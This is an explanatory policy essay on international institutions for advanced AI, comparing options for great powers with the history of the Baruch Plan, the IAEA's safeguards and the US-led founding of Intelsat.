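# International institutions for advanced AI, and whether great powers should join, lead or stay out

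## What an international AI institution could do, and the choices open to a great power

An international institution for artificial intelligence (AI) is a body through which several states study the technology, agree on rules for it, check that members follow them, or build AI systems together. Governments worked on several such bodies in 2026. As Tanner, Kerry and colleagues recount in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva that July for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier and plans to host in Shanghai. Ten new partners joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that deals with the supply of chips and minerals.

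The United States and China hold most of the computing power that AI needs. What any of these bodies can achieve therefore depends largely on whether the two states join it, set up something of their own, or ignore it.

### Why AI is a matter between states

Some of the harm that AI can do crosses borders. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts whom the UN asked to assess the evidence, gives an example. During tests in 2026, an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. People run the same software all over the world, so a model that finds such flaws in one country matters to users in every other. The panel also found that developers lack reliable methods for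 keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that poorer countries are the most exposed because they rely on foreign software and have little capacity to respond. A government can regulate only the developers on its own territory.

A race between states can also discourage safety testing. Suppose two governments each oversee companies working at the frontier, meaning on the most capable AI systems, and each could require six months of testing before a new model is used. A state that imposes the delay loses sales and perhaps military advantage, while everyone benefits from the added safety. A rival that benefits without accepting the same restraint is free riding. If the rival presses on, the cautious state falls behind and the danger hardly shrinks. Both governments may prefer that both test rather than neither, but neither will go first.

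How strong this pressure is depends on what each government believes about the other, whether or not those beliefs are true. *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, says that "democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead" (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026). A Chinese official who takes that sentence as a guide to American policy has a reason to hurry, whatever American officials intend. The pressure eases if one side is so far ahead that the other sees no point in chasing, or if both come to think that a badly controlled system would hurt its owner as much as anyone. Companies race as well. According to the United Nations panel, private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, and these firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

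### Where the computing power is

How much an institution needs a particular state depends on the resources that state has. The usual measure is compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. The United Nations panel reported that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent. A great power here is a state whose absence would leave a large part of frontier AI outside any rules. Only the United States and China currently qualify. A middle power has useful money, talent or a position in the supply chain, but no frontier AI industry on their scale.

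The figure is rough. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched company announcements, news reports and public rankings for large clusters of AI chips. Their national shares are based on 470 systems, with data up to early 2025, and by their own estimate the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), from Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the data, estimates that the dataset is missing more than 96 per cent of the AI chips that Google designs for itself and about 98 per cent of those that Nvidia, the leading American designer, made for sale in China. The first omission understates the American share and the second understates the Chinese share, so they offset each other to an unknown degree. Pilz and colleagues thought the overall distribution was broadly representative.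 Epoch AI has since retired the dataset, and warns on its *GPU Clusters* page that national shares may change dramatically.

A newer Epoch AI estimate relies mainly on customs records, since companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. According to the Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the United States obtained 72 per cent of the AI compute that the world has acquired since 2022, and 78 per cent of what it acquired in the first half of 2026. China's share was about 10 per cent by performance and 18 per cent by number of chips, because Chinese buyers depend on weaker chips. The rest of the world has the remaining 18 per cent of the compute, a figure that also appears in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). The older and newer estimates are similar for the United States but differ on who comes second.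 China has half as much again as the rest of the world outside the United States on the older count, while the rest of the world has nearly twice as much as China on the newer one. Smuggling makes any figure for China even less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of smuggled chips, through 2025, equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly a third of all Chinese compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

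Shares by country also don't show who owns the machines or who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most frontier developers rent their chips, and a cluster in one country can train a model for a firm in another. A country's share of compute can also differ from its share of notable models. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so China produced about a third of the total with a much smaller share of the chips. Some middle powers also have key chip suppliers that a count of data centres would miss. The United Nations panel points to the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each works in a step of the supply chain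 where one provider has 80 per cent or more of the world market.

### Seven things an institution could do

The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models by what the body would do. The models differ a good deal in how much they need the great powers, and this section lists them roughly from least to most dependent. The review does not rank them this way.

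An international institution could assess the science of AI. The standard example of such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports on what researchers know and leaves policy to governments. Experts can write such an assessment without permission from the United States or China. But they need evidence, much of which belongs to companies in those two countries, and the United Nations panel observed that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. An agreed account of the dangers could still weaken a race by changing what each government thinks it would gain from winning.

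An international institution can host talks, as the Global Dialogue in Geneva does now. Any group of states can meet and settle on norms, and agreement may even be easier without a great power, but the norms then do not commit the states where most frontier developers work. The review *International AI Institutions* cites critics who expect very large forums to move slowly and agree only on weak terms that every member can accept. Others reply that a forum without China would produce a fractured regime.

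CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model for developing AI jointly. The more ambitious the project, the more it depends on the great powers. Middle powers could assemble the money, staff and chips for a joint safety research laboratory, as long as American export controls let them buy the chips. Miotti makes a far more ambitious proposal, in which a single international facility would alone develop the most advanced AI, under a worldwide moratorium on systems above a set amount of compute. That plan would fail if either great power refused to take part.

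An international institution could set standards for AI, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aircraft. Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify whole countries as meeting international standards of oversight. Members would raise trade barriers against uncertified countries and countries that use AI from them. This enforcement depends on the size of the members' markets, so only a large coalition could, in principle, press a great power that stayed out to comply.

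**Sharing benefits.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a bank of reactor fuel that states can draw on under certain conditions. An AI counterpart might offer access to models or computing time, most of which the great powers own. Stafford and Trager see a bargain in which a clear leader shares its technology, or the wealth that comes from it, and states with little hope of catching up agree not to race. But a system useful to a hospital may also be useful to an attacker, so sharing the benefits can spread the danger.

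**Responding to emergencies.** A 1986 convention commits states to notify others early of a nuclear accident. A similar arrangement for AI would depend on reporting by the state where the trouble starts, most likely one of the two great powers. Victims elsewhere could also raise the alarm, but later. The *International AI Institutions* review adds that any response coordinated between governments may be too slow once a dangerous system is in use.

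**Verification** means checking, by inspection, monitoring or technical means, that a state keeps its commitments, as the IAEA's inspectors do for nuclear material. This function bears most directly on the race, because a government that can see its rival being cautious no longer has to guess. It also depends most on the great powers' participation, since the institution would have to inspect their data centres. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, put the 60 or so largest sites, some of them still under construction, at about 27 per cent of the AI compute deployed worldwide. Inspectors who visited only those sites would therefore miss most of the chips, though not the places best suited to training the biggest models. The review records Drexel and Depp's objection that even if inspection worked technically, states would find such intrusive oversight prohibitively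 hard to negotiate.

### Joining, leading and staying out

Faced with a body of this kind, a great power has three broad choices.

A great power can join an international AI institution as a member bound by its rules. It can also back the institution with money, access or political support, with or without joining. A government that will not accept inspectors, for example, may still pay for a laboratory or lend its scientists.

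A great power can lead by founding an institution or grouping and keeping the main say over its rules and membership. The body may be a club that admits only states with certain values, alliances or capabilities, or it may be open to every sovereign state. In either case, the founder may keep control by hosting the headquarters, funding the budget or drafting the rules.

A great power can also stay out, neither joining nor backing an institution, and keep full freedom of action. It can still pursue its own policy. The *International AI Institutions* review describes how a state can act unilaterally by regulating at home and letting the effects spread abroad, for instance through export controls on chips.

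A state makes this choice separately for each institution, and often chooses differently from one to the next. In the summer of 2026 the United States hosted the Pax Silica summit in Washington and, less than two weeks later, sent a White House adviser to the Geneva dialogue. Tanner and colleagues describe the latter as participation at the working level. It counts as backing only in a weak sense, since the dialogue is not binding.

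### What makes an institution neutral

Many proposals call for a neutral institution, designed so that no great power or bloc can control it. Five tests cover most of what is in dispute about neutrality.

Most discussions start with where the institution would be based, because the host state issues the visas and its courts and police are close at hand. The *International AI Institutions* review summarises a proposal by Erdélyi and Goldsmith for a neutral host country. Shanghai would not be a neutral seat for the World AI Cooperation Organization, whatever the organization's other rules turn out to be. The Global Dialogue had a neutral host in Geneva in 2026, but is due to meet in New York in 2027.

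The main funding choices are who pays and whether they can attach conditions or stop paying. Chowdhury proposes that AI companies fund a global regulator through unconditional contributions. This would reduce governments' control over the regulator, but because so much of the industry is American, it could leave the regulator dependent on firms from one country.

The test of a voting rule is whether one state, alone or with friendly states, can push a decision through or block it. Equal votes and a simple majority protect small members but may drive great powers away. Consensus reassures great powers by giving every member a veto, but a body that requires it can be neutral and still unable to act. Gutierrez's proposal for a multilateral AI initiative takes a middle course by requiring a supermajority for decisions.

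The issue with staff is who appoints them and whose instructions they follow. The 40 members of the United Nations panel serve in a personal capacity and represent no government. Two come from the United States and two from China.

Access to secrets is a problem specific to institutions that handle dangerous or valuable technology. An inspector who sees how a company trains its models learns things a rival would pay for, and a joint laboratory's own models are worth stealing. Trager and colleagues would limit the exposure by leaving inspection to each country's regulator, while the international body certifies the country as a whole. For a joint safety project, Ho and colleagues suggest dividing information among staff and restricting how they can use the models. Each safeguard has a drawback, because a body that sees fewer secrets must take more on trust.

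An institution can pass some of these tests and fail others. A laboratory in Geneva with equal votes and an independent staff would pass the tests of seat, votes and staff. But if it rented all its computing power from an American cloud company, the American government could halt its work by forbidding the company to serve it. The United Nations panel has a milder form of this weakness. Its members answer to no government, but they depend on voluntary disclosure by companies in the United States and China for much of what they would need to know about frontier models.

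## Nuclear energy: the Baruch Plan and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Governments have tried twice to place nuclear technology under an international institution. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body should own or run every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused. In 1957 both superpowers joined a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors now check that countries without nuclear weapons do not make them from civilian material. The agency has lasted, and people who want an international institution for AI often use it as a model.

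### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what controls on atomic energy the country should propose at the United Nations. The committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, shaped much of its thinking.

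In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the approach most people had in mind, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. Building a power station and building a bomb require mostly the same work, so a country could lawfully build mines, processing plants and stocks of explosive material, then switch to weapons whenever it chose. To prevent that, inspectors would have to watch every stage. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 of them, and they would have to check on the staff as well as the instruments. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such dreary work. They also expected inspectors who did no research of their own to overlook any factory that ran on a principle new to them.

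The consultants based their alternative on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so anyone who controls the uranium controls the whole field. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium, run all the plants that turned it into bomb material, and be the only body to research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still operate small research reactors and some power stations under licence. This would make inspection much simpler. Any dangerous plant outside the authority's hands would be illegal, so inspectors would no longer have to guess what a government meant to do with it.

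The authority would have no significant army. Barnard and colleagues proposed to spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If a government seized those on its own soil, other countries would have a clear warning, and the government would gain no lead because its rivals could seize the ones on their soil.

The consultants left open the date on which the United States would stop making bombs. The United States would hand over control in stages, beginning with raw materials and ending with explosives, on a timetable fixed by the charter. American plants would stay on American soil throughout. The consultants wrote that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure of secrets might save up to one year for a country able to build a bomb in five.

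### Two plans in the wrong order for each other

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a new body of twelve states. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Truman picked him largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, so he changed the proposal. He returned most mining and refining to private industry, under licence from the authority, and added penalties. The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

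In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in full as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed that the world first agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and fix punishments for violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after that, and by then the authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy. Baruch estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so punishment had to be fast. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto the Council's decisions on sanctions. Baruch therefore demanded that no state be able to use its veto to protect itself after breaking the atomic treaty.

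Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he wanted states to outlaw atomic weapons at once, destroy all stocks within three months, and pass national laws against violations within six months. Committees would meanwhile study how to prevent misuse. The veto would remain "in any circumstances".

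Each plan required the other side to take the main risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the authority would have begun by surveying uranium everywhere, including in the Soviet Union, while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans did not know about its uranium and its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to reveal both at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the stages as a hidden American veto, since Washington could learn what it wanted and then withdraw, having given up little. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, its only advantage, before anyone could check whether Soviet engineers were building one.

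The Soviet position shifted that autumn, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that a scientific adviser warned in October that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*), but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

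On 30 December 1946, ten states on the Commission approved a report that contained the American principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. That evening the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home a list of Gromyko's main objections: the control system was not under the Security Council, the clauses on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and a ban on the weapons should have come first. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, less than a year before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

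### Why the plan failed

Soviet leaders had reasons for distrust that went beyond ideology. The United States could count on most votes in the United Nations, and one Soviet adviser predicted that an international authority would in practice be an American one. Inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet mines and laboratories were. This was a real danger because, as Zaidi and Dafoe record, several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to follow its own policies without outside interference or control.

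The American terms made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse. The demand on the veto allowed Gromyko to make a respectable argument that he was defending the UN Charter, and it gained the United States almost nothing. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, other states could act against it, by war if necessary, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could not easily back down.

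But better terms would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. This is only one man's recollection, but it fits the timing and speed of the Soviet programme. The United States was no more willing to disarm. Its army was shrinking, it relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe, and many officials thought the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb.

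Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each strong enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. The most general was a conflict between transparency and security. Any monitoring thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and weaker monitoring would have left the United States unsure of Soviet compliance. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as rough equality in both nuclear and conventional arms, or a Soviet Union content with second place. They also warn against drawing too much from one episode, especially when historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American.

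The case shows what a leading state can and cannot get by designing an institution itself. The United States wrote the plan, won ten of twelve votes, and lost nothing material, since its bomb factories ran throughout the talks. But it did not get the Soviet agreement it needed. By Zaidi and Dafoe's count, the world's nuclear bombs went from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial controls aimed at particular dangers. The superpowers tried partial controls next.

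### An agency that left the superpowers' weapons alone

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would receive nuclear material from the countries that had it and make it available for power, medicine and farming elsewhere. Soviet leaders were sceptical but joined the negotiations because they did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy worldwide, and they hoped for political influence and scientific contacts. The agency's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force in July 1957. It did not restrict either superpower's arsenal, so it avoided the dispute that had defeated the Baruch Plan.

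For some years the agency could inspect little. Its safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, applied mainly to projects it supported or to supplies whose seller insisted on them. India led other developing countries in resisting stricter rules, and the Soviet Union sided with them.

Moscow changed its mind in the 1960s. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Soviet leaders feared that West Germany might be next. American leaders did not want more nuclear states either. The two governments could not agree to limit their own weapons, but they found it much easier to agree on limiting other countries, and together they drafted most of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon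 states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept the agency's safeguards on all its nuclear material. In exchange, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Frustration over the disarmament promise led many non-nuclear states to write a treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons outright.

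The NPT required ratification by its main sponsors, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and by 40 other states before it could take effect, which it did in March 1970. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

The agency's location and staff rules help keep it neutral. It is based in Vienna, the capital of a country that declared permanent neutrality in 1955, after the four occupying powers withdrew their troops. Neither superpower could therefore use a host's powers against the other. The staff may not take instructions from any government, though a country can refuse an individual inspector.

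A Board of Governors with 35 members makes the main decisions. The outgoing board gives 13 seats to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, taking account of region, and a conference of all member states elects the other 22. In practice the great powers always have a seat, but they have no veto. Under Article VI of the Statute, each board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, while the budget needs two thirds. Changing the board's composition is harder. A history of the board by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2026), titles its chapter on the talks of 1979 to 1981 "Consultations Without End". IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* explains that members approved an enlargement to 43 seats in 1999, but it cannot take effect until two thirds of all member states accept it, and by September 2024 too few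 had done so.

Majority voting gives the agency part of what Baruch wanted, because a great power cannot stop the board from finding that a country has broken its safeguards agreement. In June 2025, the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China opposed. But the board's strongest remedy is to report the matter to the Security Council, where the five permanent members can still use their vetoes to protect themselves and their friends.

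Under Article XIV of the Statute, members share the agency's running costs on a scale that follows the principles the United Nations uses to divide its own budget. Rich countries therefore pay the most, and the American share is about a quarter. No single member can close the agency by refusing to pay, but a long American refusal would hurt it badly. Around 2021, the IAEA acknowledged that money for safeguards had not kept pace with demand, even without such a refusal.

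### How inspectors count nuclear material

Safeguards turn a political question, whether a government is keeping its promise, into something close to an audit. A country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors check the accounts, measure samples, and put seals and cameras on stores. For each plant they compare what should be there with what they find. The difference, which the agency calls material unaccounted for, is

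opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A large positive figure means that material has gone missing or that somebody has measured badly.

The agency uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large is too large. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the agency's definition as the approximate amount of material from which one cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the atoms are fissile uranium-235. For uranium below that level, which a country would have to enrich further to make a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Reactor fuel typically contains about 4 per cent uranium-235, so a country would have to divert nearly two tonnes of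 it to obtain that much.

These numbers are conventions, and critics say they are too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a skilled designer can use less. The numbers are also hard to apply in the largest plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, its accounts will be uncertain by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard. Inspectors at such plants therefore have to rely on cameras, sensors and frequent smaller checks as well as the annual balance.

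Inspectors must also find a diversion in time for other countries to respond. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that detection time should roughly match the time a country would need to turn the material into weapon parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The agency's usual goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. But the agency estimates that a prepared country could convert plutonium metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days, so it might finish before a monthly inspection.

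The agency cannot stop such a country, but its inspectors can raise the alarm, and a government that expects them to may decide that the risk is too great.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and for two decades the agency found its nuclear accounts in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to look anywhere in the country. They discovered a secret programme that employed thousands of people and had pursued several ways of enriching uranium. One was electromagnetic separation, which American engineers had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as wasteful. Few analysts had expected anyone to revive it. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre that the agency's inspectors visited about twice a year, in buildings they did not enter. After invading Kuwait in 1990,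 Iraq had also begun to prepare safeguarded reactor fuel for use in a bomb, and planned to extract the uranium between inspections.

The inspectors had done the job governments gave them, which was to check the material that Iraq declared. Iraq did not declare the secret plants. Barnard and colleagues had warned in 1946 that inspectors would not look for a type of factory they did not expect. They had wanted an authority with its own scientists and mines to avoid that weakness, but the superpowers then created an agency with only inspectors.

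The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it must declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture of key equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. The main purpose is to find what a country has not declared.

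A country can decline the protocol and remain a member in good standing. According to the IAEA, 136 states had it in force by about 2021, more than two thirds of those with safeguards agreements. Iran signed in 2003 but stopped applying it in February 2021, when other governments were more worried about its nuclear programme than any other country's. Countries that cooperate can be rewarded with less frequent inspections, because the agency can accept longer detection times where it has concluded that nothing is hidden.

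### How far the model fits AI

In September 2026 the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, cited the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) makes the comparison in detail. It proposes an international AI agency that would monitor how each country regulates its most capable systems, and a chip agreement as the counterpart to the NPT. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced AI chips. Countries would gain access to the chips in return for accepting inspection, as they do with nuclear reactors and fuel.

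Belfield's best argument is about hardware. Developers train the largest models in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which people can count, register and trace. The chips come from very few suppliers. He notes that each type of equipment on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. By this measure, AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology.

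The comparison with nuclear material is weaker for the software that runs on AI chips than for the chips themselves. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so an audit of stocks and shipments would not reveal the theft. Inspectors can also measure whether uranium is fit for a bomb, but they cannot tell what AI chips are running by looking at them.

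AI also has no stable equivalent of the significant quantity. A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did when the agency adopted that figure. Regulators have used a similar threshold for AI, and Belfield holds that a model deserves extra scrutiny if its training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability. If that number halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, far below the threshold. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements, or ways to spread training over many small sites, would undercut his proposals. Barnard and colleagues recognised that their own plan also depended on what the technology required. They wrote that protection against the misuse of atomic energy would be vastly more difficult if people could get it from clay or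 iron instead of uranium.

Zaidi and Dafoe add differences that affect whether states would agree at all. Governments owned nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies build most AI and already earn money from it. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, while some of the dangers of AI are still theoretical. The military value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, which gives rivals a natural point at which to stop. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no such plateau for AI. They also thought nuclear activities were easier to verify than AI, which seems to contradict Belfield, but the disagreement is partly about what is being verified. Belfield is probably right about the training of the largest models, and Zaidi and Dafoe about the copying and use of models afterwards.

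The most serious mismatch is in which countries the nuclear agency inspects. Its full safeguards apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have made voluntary offers, under which they choose which civilian plants the agency may see. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's 2024 conclusions about those five covered only "selected facilities". In 1967 President Johnson promised to open American civilian plants so that countries such as West Germany and Japan could not complain that inspection put only their industries at a disadvantage. The offers were never meant to restrain the American or Soviet arsenal.

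An AI agency on the same pattern would fully inspect every country except the United States and China. By the estimates discussed earlier, the inspected countries hold between 10 and 18 per cent of the world's AI compute. Such an agency could still be useful if the main danger was that dangerous systems would spread to more states and groups. Spread was a large part of the nuclear danger, and the record there is respectable. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. It is uncertain how much of this is due to inspection, since American and Soviet alliances also protected and restrained many countries that could have built a bomb.

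If the main danger is a race between the two leading states, the agency is a much less useful guide. Its inspectors never counted American or Soviet warheads. The superpowers eventually limited their warheads through treaties with each other, and used their own satellites and, from 1988, their own inspectors to check compliance.

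## Intelsat: a satellite organisation led by the United States

The Soviet Union could refuse the Baruch Plan because it was able to build its own bomb. In the 1960s the United States designed another international body around a technology in which it led, but most of the states it wanted as members had nothing comparable of their own. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, built and owned satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. The United States held a majority of the votes for more than eight years, and an American company managed the system for about fifteen.

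### Why Washington wanted partners

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell the history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a worldwide satellite network. The Soviet Union led in space flight, but American engineers were ahead in communications satellites, and a network that served poor countries as well as rich ones would be good propaganda.

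Officials also wanted to forestall a satellite system planned by AT&T, the telephone company that handled almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T's satellites would have orbited at medium altitude and moved across the sky, so the system would have needed many of them, as well as expensive ground stations. Most of the profitable traffic was between North America and Europe. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

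The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which the US Congress passed that August, declared a policy of setting up a commercial system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries". It created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with a public task. Telephone and telegraph carriers could own half its shares and the general public the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the President appointed three more directors. Title III of the act, reproduced in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, also allowed Comsat to own and run a system by itself. The company raised $200 million from investors in June 1964 and had ordered its first satellite before any treaty existed. Foreign governments therefore knew that the Americans could go ahead without them.

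Within a month of the act, American officials had decided to keep the talks out of the United Nations, where they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand equal votes. They negotiated instead with the western European states, which bargained as a bloc, and brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. According to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), fifteen countries signed the interim agreements on 20 August 1964, and eleven of the signatures took legal effect.

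### What 61 per cent of the votes could do

Each member had a percentage quota that set its share of the costs, its share of satellite ownership, and its votes on the governing committee. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, which raised the American figure. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the initial quotas.

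| Member | Quota in 1964 (per cent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten other states together | 5.7 |

The committee had to try to reach unanimous decisions. If it could not, a simple majority of votes settled ordinary matters, so Comsat, which cast the American votes, could decide them alone.

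Fourteen matters required a larger majority, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, prices and Comsat's own fee. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. The United States started with 61 per cent, so the threshold was then 73.5 per cent. The other eighteen states had 39 per cent in total and could not reach it without the United States. The United States also needed some European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points. Support from Britain and France, with 14.5 points, would be enough, but support from Britain and Canada, with 12.15, would fall just short.

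For the most urgent of these decisions, those needed to build and launch the first satellites, the margin fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay the programme for two months but could not stop it. Britain had 8.4 points, just too few to supply the margin by itself.

New members could not dilute the American majority away. Founders' quotas shrank in proportion as other states joined, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83 per cent of 61, or 50.6. (Forethought gives the opening share as 60.1 per cent, but that would have allowed it to drop just below half.)

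Comsat's management role probably mattered as much as its votes. It prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose contractors and signed the contracts in its own name, though any contract above $500,000 needed the committee's approval. According to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the 1964 terms allowed Intelsat to act only through one of its members, Comsat. Comsat thus proposed plans, cast 61 per cent of the votes on them and carried them out. The committee took most decisions unanimously, perhaps because Comsat took its partners' wishes into account, or perhaps only because they saw no point in voting against it.

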